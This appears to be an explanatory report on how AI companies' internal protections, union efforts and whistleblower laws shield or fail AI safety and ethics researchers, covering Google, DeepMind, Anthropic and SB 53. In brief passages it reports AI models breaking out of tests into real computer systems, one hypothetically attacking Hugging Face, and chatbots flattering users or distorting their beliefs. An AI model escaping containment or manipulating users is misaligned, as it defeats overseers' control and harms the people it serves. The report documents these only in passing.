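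Dean did not take up the idea of leading the review body. On 1 April Turner sent the proposal directly to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. By Turner's account, they did not reply at first, then sent him to more junior colleagues, who seemed enthusiastic but said an answer would take months. One of the senior staff asked him to come back with updates. Turner asked them to decide whether Hassabis should look at the proposal again, and heard nothing more.

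Google signed the agreement on 27 April. It let the Pentagon use Gemini on secret networks for "any lawful government purpose", according to Ground News' *A Google Researcher Says He's 'Ashamed'*. More than 600 employees had asked Pichai to refuse classified work, according to Semafor's *Google staff protest AI-Pentagon deal* (2026). Their letter also asked for a permanent ethics board that included employees (Quartz, 2026). Turner learned of the deal from a group chat late at night. He wrote that its limits on weapons and surveillance don't bind the Pentagon, because they are worded only as things it "should not" do, and that Google had agreed it could not veto particular uses.

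Google defended the agreement as part of its support for government agencies on classified and unclassified projects. Its statement did not address Turner's proposal, so Turner is the only source for how Google handled the proposal. He paraphrases private conversations and warns that readers cannot check his descriptions. He also acknowledges that the policy staff may have had a legitimate reason for the delay. A delay of several months would not be unusual for a document that could bind the whole company, but Google signed the contract 26 days after he sent the proposal to Hassabis.

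Turner guesses that Dean never threatened to leave, because otherwise the contract would contain at least one binding limit. This reasoning is weak, since the Pentagon had just punished one supplier for insisting on limits and might have refused Google's too. But Turner also reports that Google stopped bidding for a drone contract, apparently after an ethics review, so its internal checks can still block some military work. These checks are less useful for an agreement that covers any lawful purpose, because Google may never learn what the Pentagon does with the model.

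His proposal had its own weakness. It relied on the chief scientist to appoint the review body, and in August Dean left Google, on the day of the leadership change, to start a company with Google as an investor. Turner notes that nothing public connects Dean's departure with the Pentagon. If Google had adopted the proposal in April, Pichai would have been choosing a new head for the system within four months.

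### Later resignations and a ban on criticism

Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer in Britain, followed in October, resigning over the company's military contracts (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). In the spring she had told Bloomberg that Google answered employees' concerns by encouraging them to trust its leaders, "but it's all left very broad" (quoted in IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*). *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the BBC found other staff had left or were preparing to.

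In November the *Washington Post* reported that many DeepMind employees had signed contracts forbidding them to criticise Google, even after they left. According to *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026), dozens of them joined an internal discussion of the clause, and some compared it to George Orwell's *1984*. OpenAI had put a similar promise in its exit papers, but many DeepMind employees had to sign theirs to be hired.

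Google told the *Post* that it had always encouraged open discussion of safety and did not plan to enforce the clause against people who had left. The company has begun leaving the clause out of new contracts but has not changed the old ones, according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*. If Google does not intend to use the clause, it would lose very little by releasing everyone from it. An employee deciding whether to speak has to consider what a future manager might do. One employee told the *Post* that the purpose of an unenforceable clause was "to basically intimidate people".

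### Anthropic's scaling policy

Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, has relied more than Google on written rules. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, first published in September 2023, set out safety levels based on those of biology laboratories. Anthropic had to give models with more dangerous capabilities stronger protection against theft and misuse. It promised to delay a model's release or pause the training of more powerful models if it could not meet the requirements for a level.

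Anthropic's policy gave its testers unusual influence because a test result could itself require action. An ethics researcher at Google or Microsoft who found a serious fault had to persuade someone to act on it. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the stricter protections of the policy's third level because testers could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction.

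But Anthropic could change its own rules. Eight days before that release, it narrowed the third level's security requirements so that they no longer covered sophisticated insiders. The policy also let Anthropic lower its protections if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones. Management proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board but had no veto over the changes.

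On 24 February 2026 Anthropic removed the promise to pause unilaterally. The new version separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and put the strictest measures in the second group. Anthropic promised to publish safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models, with outside review in some cases. *Time* reported that the company would still delay development if its leaders believed both that it was ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

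Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that it would not help anyone if the company stopped training models while competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic added that the science of testing was less clear than it had hoped, and that many results did not show whether a model was dangerous. It also said governments had done little to impose common rules.

The argument about competitors has some force. If five companies are building equally dangerous systems and one stops, the danger falls by a fifth at most, and by less if the other four hire its researchers and win its customers. But Anthropic knew about its competitors when it made the promise. A commitment to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company, and Anthropic had dropped the commitment by the time that was true. Chris Painter of METR read a draft of the new policy and worried that without fixed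 thresholds the danger could rise gradually, with no single moment that would cause alarm.

Two days after publishing the new policy, Anthropic kept a different promise, although this hurt the company considerably. It told the Pentagon that it would not remove the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons in its contract. Turner, who criticizes Google harshly, cites this as a case where a company put ethics ahead of commercial pressure. No trust or policy is known to have forced Anthropic's leaders to refuse. They kept one promise and dropped another because they judged the two differently, so even the refusal is evidence more about those leaders than about the company's structure.

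### Mrinank Sharma, Jacob Coxon and the November statement

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned on 9 February, two weeks before the policy changed. He had worked on chatbots' tendency to flatter users and on defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism. In a public letter he wrote that "the world is in peril" from AI, bioweapons and a series of connected crises. He added that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, and that people at Anthropic "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He planned to return to Britain and perhaps study poetry.

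Anthropic told CNN that it was grateful for Sharma's work, and pointed out that he had been neither its head of safety nor in charge of its safeguards as a whole. Some headlines had suggested otherwise. Blueprint for Free Speech later described him as warning that AI was evolving faster than people could control it, but his letter was vaguer. He did not mention the scaling policy in it, accuse the company of a specific failure or describe any punishment for raising concerns, so the letter is poor evidence that he left because of the coming change.

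Sharma's last research at Anthropic suggests that he had considerable freedom to publish. In January 2026 he and his colleagues released a study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the company's chatbot. They looked for cases where Claude might distort users' beliefs or values, or push them into actions they would later regret. Severe cases made up fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, which could still affect many people. Users tended to rate the riskier conversations more highly, which would be awkward for a company that measures itself by user satisfaction. DeepMind's responsibility team also researched chatbots' psychological effects.

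Jacob Coxon's criticism was much more direct. In September, after three years of research at OpenAI and Anthropic, he resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that improves itself. Anthropic had admitted that summer that its models, like OpenAI's, had broken out of tests and into real computer systems. *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. Few dissenters at Google or OpenAI had been willing to speak out under their own names while still employed there.

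On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning against self-improving AI while trying to build it first. The organisers also cited the February change to Anthropic's scaling policy. TNW reported that the signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. Some signatories want AI to develop faster, and presumably object more to Anthropic's inconsistency than to its speed.

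Anthropic has long answered the charge of inconsistency by describing its whole business as a bet that powerful AI is coming anyway, and that it is better to have developers who care about safety among the leaders. The bet gives the company a reason to keep up with its competitors whatever its own tests find. The bet would be easier to defend if Anthropic said in advance what evidence would make it stop, as it tried to do in the earlier version of its policy.

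### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is Anthropic's main protection against commercial pressure on its leaders. The trustees may not directly own Anthropic shares, and they elect a majority of the company's board. That majority could dismiss the chief executive, reject a change to the scaling policy or hold back a model. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which legally allows its directors to weigh the company's mission against its profits.

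The trustees cannot order any of this themselves. They choose directors and depend on them to act, and the directors must still consider shareholders' financial interests. If the board neglected the mission, only shareholders with a large enough holding could sue, not employees or the public. The trust also does not protect individual researchers, whom management can move or dismiss like any other employees.

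When Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, it described how this would work after the listing. According to *Fortune*, a company belonging to the seven co-founders will hold a single share with 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except the directors the trust elects. The founders can give away most of their wealth, as they have pledged to, without losing this vote. It lapses only if the company has fewer than three of them as members for 90 days. Ordinary shareholders will therefore have almost no power to make Anthropic prioritize either profit or safety.

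The trust has no end date, but Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change its powers without the trustees' consent. If the founders' shares count in such a vote, outside investors could not change those powers alone, and the trust's survival would depend largely on the people it is supposed to supervise.

### How each protection can be changed

| Protection | What it gives researchers | Who can change it |
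|---|---|---|
| A team's place in the company | Access to models and a manager who may defend them | Senior executives, by internal announcement |
| A published commitment | A rule that can turn a test result into an action | At Google, executives; at Anthropic, the board, on management's proposal |
| A board with power over management | Someone who can overrule the chief executive | Whoever elects the directors or can amend the company's constitution |

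A team's place in the company is the easiest thing to change. Google moved responsibility staff in 2022, 2024 and 2026 without needing agreement from anyone outside its management. The public learned of the latest move because someone showed a journalist the email. But a team's place also determines what its members see every day, and a policy or a board can't easily make up for the loss of that access.

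A company can change a published commitment almost as easily, but the change is harder to hide. Critics could compare the old and new versions of Anthropic's policy line by line. They could also compare the versions of Google's principles when Hassabis told an interviewer that "nothing's changed" about them after he had announced the removal of two prohibitions. Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain significant changes within 30 days. A company that breaks its framework can be fined up to $1 million, but it can avoid the fine by rewriting the framework first.

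A board is the hardest of the three to change, and the only one that can overrule a chief executive. Hassabis doubted that a board would do the right thing "when it came to the crunch". OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman but gave way once the staff rebelled. Turner replies that a single executive faces the same pressure with less scrutiny, and also has shares and friendships in the company. At Alphabet, the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin control just over half of the votes, so the board is unlikely to overrule management on ethics unless the founders want it to. Anthropic's trustees have no shares to lose, but no public dispute has yet shown whether their directors would stop a launch that the founders wanted.

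## Protections tried since 2021: outside institutes, contracts and whistleblower law

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic can weaken the protections they give their own researchers. Since 2021, researchers and their supporters have also tried protections that an employer can't withdraw on its own: jobs outside the companies, unions, limits on secrecy agreements, and laws against retaliation.

### Research outside the companies

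On 2 December 2021, a year to the day after leaving Google, Timnit Gebru announced the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), whose staff work from several countries. The *Washington Post* reported that DAIR had $3.7 million from the Ford, MacArthur, Rockefeller and Open Society foundations and the Kapor Center. That would pay about 12 people for one year at $300,000 each, a rough cost for a researcher at a large technology company.

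DAIR has mostly studied subjects that a technology company would have little reason to pay for. Raesetje Sefala, its first research fellow, worked with Gebru and others to label 6,768 satellite images so that researchers could trace how South Africa's townships and wealthy suburbs changed between 2006 and 2017. Apartheid governments forced Black people to live in townships, but the country's census put townships in the same category as wealthy suburbs. In 2024 DAIR and partners in Germany began publishing the Data Workers' Inquiry, in which people who label training data or moderate content investigate their own workplaces.

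The institute's staff can also publish arguments that would probably not pass a company's publication review. In 2024 Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres traced the pursuit of artificial general intelligence to a group of ideologies that they linked with eugenics. Critics called the argument guilt by association.

DAIR's researchers therefore choose their own research questions and publish their findings, but they have no say over companies' products, and their jobs last only as long as the grants. The foundations that fund DAIR have preferences too, but they don't sell the systems it studies.

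Researchers who work outside a company also have less access to its records and models. Sefala needed no company's permission to study satellite images, but a study of how a chatbot treats millions of users depends on the company's records. Companies can also withdraw existing access. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers at New York University who were collecting political advertisements through a browser extension that volunteers had installed. Facebook said it had to protect users' privacy under an order from the Federal Trade Commission, but the Commission replied that the order did not require it to disable the accounts. In March 2023 OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would withdraw Codex, a programming model that about 100 research papers had used. It kept the model available to researchers after they complained.

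*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended "safe harbors", or legal protection for outsiders who test AI systems. Governor Gavin Newsom had requested the report, and Inioluwa Deborah Raji, who led the follow-up to *Gender Shades*, helped write it. The AI safety law that California passed three months later included no protection for these outside testers.

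### Company money in universities

Professors can have tenure, but many depend on technology companies for money. A company can pay for a laboratory's work, a doctoral student or a whole research programme, donate time on its computers, or employ a professor part-time. In 2019 Amazon and the US National Science Foundation each promised $10 million for university research on fairness in AI. The Foundation ran the selection, so Amazon could not pick the winners, but Amazon did help choose fairness as the subject.

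Mohamed Abdalla of the University of Toronto and Moustafa Abdalla of Harvard Medical School tried to count these ties. They read the CVs of 135 computer science professors who worked on AI at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley, looking for money from 14 large technology companies. WIRED reported in July 2020 that they could determine the funding of 83 professors, 48 of whom (58%) had received a grant, fellowship or similar support from these companies. Depending on how many of the other 52 had also taken company money, the share among all 135 would be between 36% and 74%.

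The share was also 58% among professors who worked on AI ethics. When the Abdallas added past jobs, internships and sabbaticals, 32 of 33 ethics researchers had some financial tie to the industry. This measure is very broad, since a summer job ten years ago counts the same as a current grant. They also found that at least two large technology companies had been among the NeurIPS conference's top sponsors every year since 2015.

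Newer studies measure company employees' share of research instead of gifts to professors. In 2023 Mohamed Abdalla and colleagues examined 78,187 papers on natural language processing and found that industry authors' presence grew by 180% between 2017 and 2022. The same year, Nur Ahmed and colleagues reported in *Science* that about 70% of new AI PhDs in North America took jobs in industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. As a result, a smaller share of the people who could audit a company's model now start their careers outside industry.

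None of these figures shows that money changed a result, though professors who want another grant may avoid subjects that would annoy a company.

Joan Donovan, who studied online disinformation at Harvard, alleged in December 2023 that the university had closed her project to please Meta. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropic company of Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, had promised Harvard $500 million for an AI institute in 2021. Harvard denied any influence and said that a faculty member had to lead such a project, which Donovan was not. No public document shows that Meta asked Harvard to act. Much university research depends on people who, like Donovan, do not have tenure.

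### Unions

On 4 January 2021, a month after Gebru left Google, more than 200 employees announced the Alphabet Workers Union. It admits temporary staff and contractors, and members pay 1% of their earnings. By 2023 it had about 1,400 members, less than 1% of Alphabet's workforce.

An American union usually has to win a vote in a workplace before the employer must negotiate with it. The Alphabet union has never held one across Google, so it can campaign and help members with legal complaints but can't bargain over publication review or anyone's dismissal. In 2023 it won a vote, 41 to 0, among contractors in Texas who worked on YouTube Music. Google refused to negotiate, saying another company, Cognizant, employed them. They lost their jobs in February 2024 when the contract ended, which Google described as its normal expiry.

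American labour law also protects non-union employees who act together over pay and conditions. But it excludes supervisors, so it would probably not have helped Gebru or Margaret Mitchell, who both managed a team. It does not clearly cover objections to a product's effects on the public either. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that about 300 DeepMind employees in London were seeking to unionise, partly because Google had dropped its ban on AI for weapons. Union contracts rarely address that kind of concern.

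### Ifeoma Ozoma and the Silenced No More Act

Ifeoma Ozoma left Pinterest, the image-sharing company, in 2020 after signing a non-disclosure agreement. That June she and a colleague, Aerica Shimizu Banks, broke their agreements and publicly accused the company of underpaying them and retaliating when they complained. Pinterest said at the time that it had investigated and treated both women fairly.

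A 2018 California law limited secrecy in settlements over sex discrimination but did not mention race. Ozoma and Banks, who are Black women, were alleging both kinds of discrimination. Ozoma worked with Connie Leyva, a state senator, on a bill to close the gap. The Silenced No More Act, in force since January 2022, bars employers in California from using settlements or exit agreements to stop people from describing harassment or discrimination at work based on race, sex, disability or another protected trait. Companies can still keep settlement amounts and trade secrets confidential.

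The act covers how a company treats its workers, but not how its products affect other people. Until 2024, despite the act, OpenAI still asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company.

### The right-to-warn letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, six of them anonymously. They asked AI companies to stop forbidding criticism about risks, to create an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and to let staff raise concerns in public as long as they protected trade secrets. They also asked companies not to punish anyone who released confidential information about a risk after every other channel had failed.

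The last request is the hardest for a company to accept, because the employee would decide when the other channels had failed, and an employee who was wrong could reveal something useful to a competitor or an attacker. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline and agreed that debate was important, but it did not adopt the four principles.

The letter's list of risks ranged from "the further entrenchment of existing inequalities" to human extinction. Most of the legislation that followed dealt only with catastrophic risks.

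### Whistleblower law in December 2026

The United States has no general whistleblower law for private companies. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that federal law protects government employees who report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but usually protects private-sector employees only when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing. If an OpenAI employee had warned the government in advance that a model might break out of a test and attack Hugging Face, it is uncertain whether the law would have protected them, because the danger was not yet a crime.

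Some insiders have used securities law instead. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave internal research to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and argued that the company had misled investors about the harm its services caused. An employee can use this route only if the company said something false or left out something investors needed to know.

| Law | Who is covered | What they may report | To whom | Remedy for retaliation |
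|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's general law (Labor Code 1102.5) | All employees in the state | A suspected breach of any law | Government, a manager, or a colleague able to investigate | Damages in court; fines of up to $10,000 |
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Employees responsible for the most serious AI risks | A catastrophic danger, or a breach of the state's AI safety rules | State attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a responsible colleague | Damages, legal fees and an early court order |
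| EU AI Act with the Whistleblower Directive, since August 2026 | Employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff | A breach of the AI Act | The company, a national authority or the EU's AI Office; sometimes the public | Compensation and interim relief under national law |
| Proposed US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former employees | A breach of federal law involving AI, or a substantial and specific danger | Congress, the Justice Department or the employer | The job back, double back pay and damages |

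California's **SB 53** became law on 29 September 2025 (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). It applies to companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Companies seldom publish these totals, and in January 2026 LawAI could identify only OpenAI and xAI as companies above this threshold (*Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*).

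Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* sets a high threshold for a catastrophic risk. There must be a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. LawAI points out that a cyberattack directed by a person doesn't count, however large. A chatbot that drove 60 users to suicide over a year would presumably not count either, since those deaths would not come from one incident.

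The act does help an employee prove retaliation. According to the text on FindLaw, the employee must show that a protected report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have taken the same action without the report. This matters in disputes like those at Google and OpenAI, where the company cited the employee's conduct as its reason. A judge can also stop a dismissal while the case continues.

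The largest companies must also let covered employees report concerns anonymously inside the company, update them each month on the company's response, and show the reports to directors every quarter. This gives a researcher a way to reach the board without relying on a manager. But an employee who uses the channel in "good faith" has no claim for retaliation without "reasonable cause" to believe the danger was real. In a team as small as seven, colleagues may also guess who sent an anonymous report.

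Before passing the bill, lawmakers cut the maximum fine for breaking the act from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower section, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. AI companies often hire contractors to attack models and look for dangerous abilities, so the section excludes some of the people most likely to find them. Winshell (2025) criticised the late changes in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The law also kept the existing $10,000 fine for retaliation, which is 0.002% of the $500 million in yearly revenue that makes a developer "large".

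**In the European Union**, the AI Act relies mostly on the 2019 Whistleblower Directive, adding breaches of the Act to the matters that people can report under it. Companies with at least 50 workers must have a reporting channel and respond within three months. If an employee shows that they were punished after making a report, the employer must justify the punishment. The Directive also covers relatives who could face retaliation at work. SB 53 does not, and LawAI notes that couples in the San Francisco area often both work in AI. The Directive protects people who go to the press if the authorities failed to act or the public was in imminent danger.

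EU law does little for employees who work in California. It doesn't cover DeepMind's London staff either, because Britain has left the EU. British law, however, protects workers who report a danger to anyone's health or safety. A contract can't remove that protection, even if it includes the clause against criticising Google that many DeepMind employees signed.

**The proposed US act**, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, led by Chuck Grassley of Iowa. *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, published by his office, says secrecy agreements discourage employees from contacting the government. The bill uses the "substantial and specific danger" standard, with no minimum number of deaths. It would also stop companies from forcing whistleblower disputes into private arbitration.

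The bill had not moved beyond its first committee by June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. That month Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, this time including contractors. The National Whistleblower Center was still campaigning for the act in mid-October.

A draft House bill from Obernolte's office, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), includes a section against retaliation. It would also override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Depending on the final wording, California employees could gain a federal protection and lose parts of SB 53.

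### A catastrophic risk and a biased product

Suppose two people work for a large AI developer in San Francisco. Ana tests models for biological risks and finds that a new one can guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus. Ben tests software that the company sells to employers and finds that it ranks Black applicants below equally qualified white applicants. Their managers decide to release both products anyway.

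SB 53 protects Ana if she tells the attorney general, because assessing such risks is her job and the possible deaths far exceed 50. She doesn't have to show that the release is illegal. An engineer on another team who happened to see the results would probably be protected only if she had reason to believe that the company had also broken a law. Neither SB 53 nor California's general law would protect a contractor, even for reporting a breach of the law, unless a court decided that she was really an employee.

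Ben can't use SB 53's protection for people who report catastrophic risks, because racial discrimination isn't one of those risks. But California's general whistleblower law protects him if he has reasonable cause to believe that the software breaks the law, and the state's rules on hiring software make that fairly easy to show. He would have more trouble if the product were a voice assistant that often misunderstood Black customers, because California's main law against discrimination by businesses usually requires intent, so even a serious fault might not be illegal.

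New York's whistleblower law extends to contractors and covers a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, so Ana would not need to predict 50 deaths. Ben would again need to suspect a breach of the law. In September 2026 the state's attorney general invited AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices, anonymously if they wished, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026).

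If they worked in Paris, Ana could report that the company had failed to assess and reduce a "systemic risk", as the AI Act requires for the most capable models. Ben would have weaker protection, because the Directive's list of EU laws leaves out those against racial discrimination. The AI Act does require developers of hiring software to look for bias in their data. That requirement was due to begin in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay it until as late as December 2027. Until it applies, Ben would have to rely on data protection law or on French law, which also protects reports of a threat to the public interest.

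The proposed US act would protect Ana's warning, and Ben's too if the software broke federal employment law. But protection from dismissal doesn't oblige anyone to act on a report. Trump's April 2025 order on disparate impact made federal enforcement less likely, so Ben might keep his job while the software stayed on sale. Ana could have a similar problem in California, where LawAI observes that the attorney general has no clear power to intervene when a danger is catastrophic but legal.

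Ben's report may be the harder one for outsiders to replace. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2019) describes a complaint that Facebook let employers show job advertisements only to men. People who never saw the advertisements could hardly complain about them because, as their lawyer said, "You don't know, as a Facebook user, what you're not seeing." Katyal argues that trade secrecy hides discrimination by algorithms and that protecting whistleblowers is one way around that secrecy. A 2016 federal law already lets employees who suspect a breach of the law give trade secrets in confidence to officials or a lawyer. It protects them from being sued over the secrets, but not from losing their jobs.

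California whistleblower law would not protect Ana or Ben for going straight to a newspaper or an outside safety group. If Ben's manager had also passed him over for promotion because he was Black, the Silenced No More Act would bar the company from using an exit agreement to stop him from saying so publicly. The act would not give him the same freedom to describe how the software treated Black applicants.

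### What happened to 30 whistleblowers

Laws against retaliation matter only if retaliation is common, and there is little data on how common it is. For *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) randomly sampled cases from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one kept by the Government Accountability Project, an American non-profit, and the other by Wikipedia. They spent 90 minutes to three hours on most cases, drawing on interviews and news reports. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries, and more than two fifths involved governments.

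Only four of the 30 people (13%) sought anonymity, and two of them were later identified. Employers or others retaliated against 57% to 67%, most often through harassment or unfair dismissal. Between 43% and 57% suffered harm to their careers, while 17% to 30% benefited. Beri and Baker give ranges because some facts were missing. For example, they confirmed career harm in 13 cases and could not rule it out in four more.

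That range doesn't include the uncertainty from studying so few people. With a random sample of 30, a count of 13 is compatible with a true rate as low as 27%, and a count of 17 with a rate as high as 73%. The 13% who sought anonymity is compatible with a true rate of about 5% to 30%. These wider ranges still describe only the people on the two lists.

The lists are a larger problem than the sample size. People who stay anonymous rarely become famous, as Beri and Baker acknowledge, so 13% almost certainly understates how many whistleblowers stay anonymous. Retaliation may make a case famous, which would exaggerate the harm, but the lists also leave out people whose employers silenced them before anyone heard of them. Beri and Baker had no comparison group of employees who saw wrongdoing and kept quiet, so they can't show what persuades someone to speak.

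The study can therefore support the claim that even successful, well-known whistleblowers often suffer for speaking out, but not an estimate of how likely a researcher at OpenAI or Google would be to lose a career. Its account of how people report is more useful because it matches other research. Half of the 30 whistleblowers first reported the problem inside their organisation, but at least 83% eventually went outside it. Laws that protect only internal complaints would not have covered those outside reports.

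Beri and Baker recommend paying whistleblowers a share of any fine, as the SEC does. They suggest 10% to 30%, or possibly more. SB 53 offers no such reward. Even if it paid 30% of its largest fine, a whistleblower would receive $300,000, less than the roughly $1.7 million Daniel Kokotajlo expected to lose by refusing to sign OpenAI's agreement.
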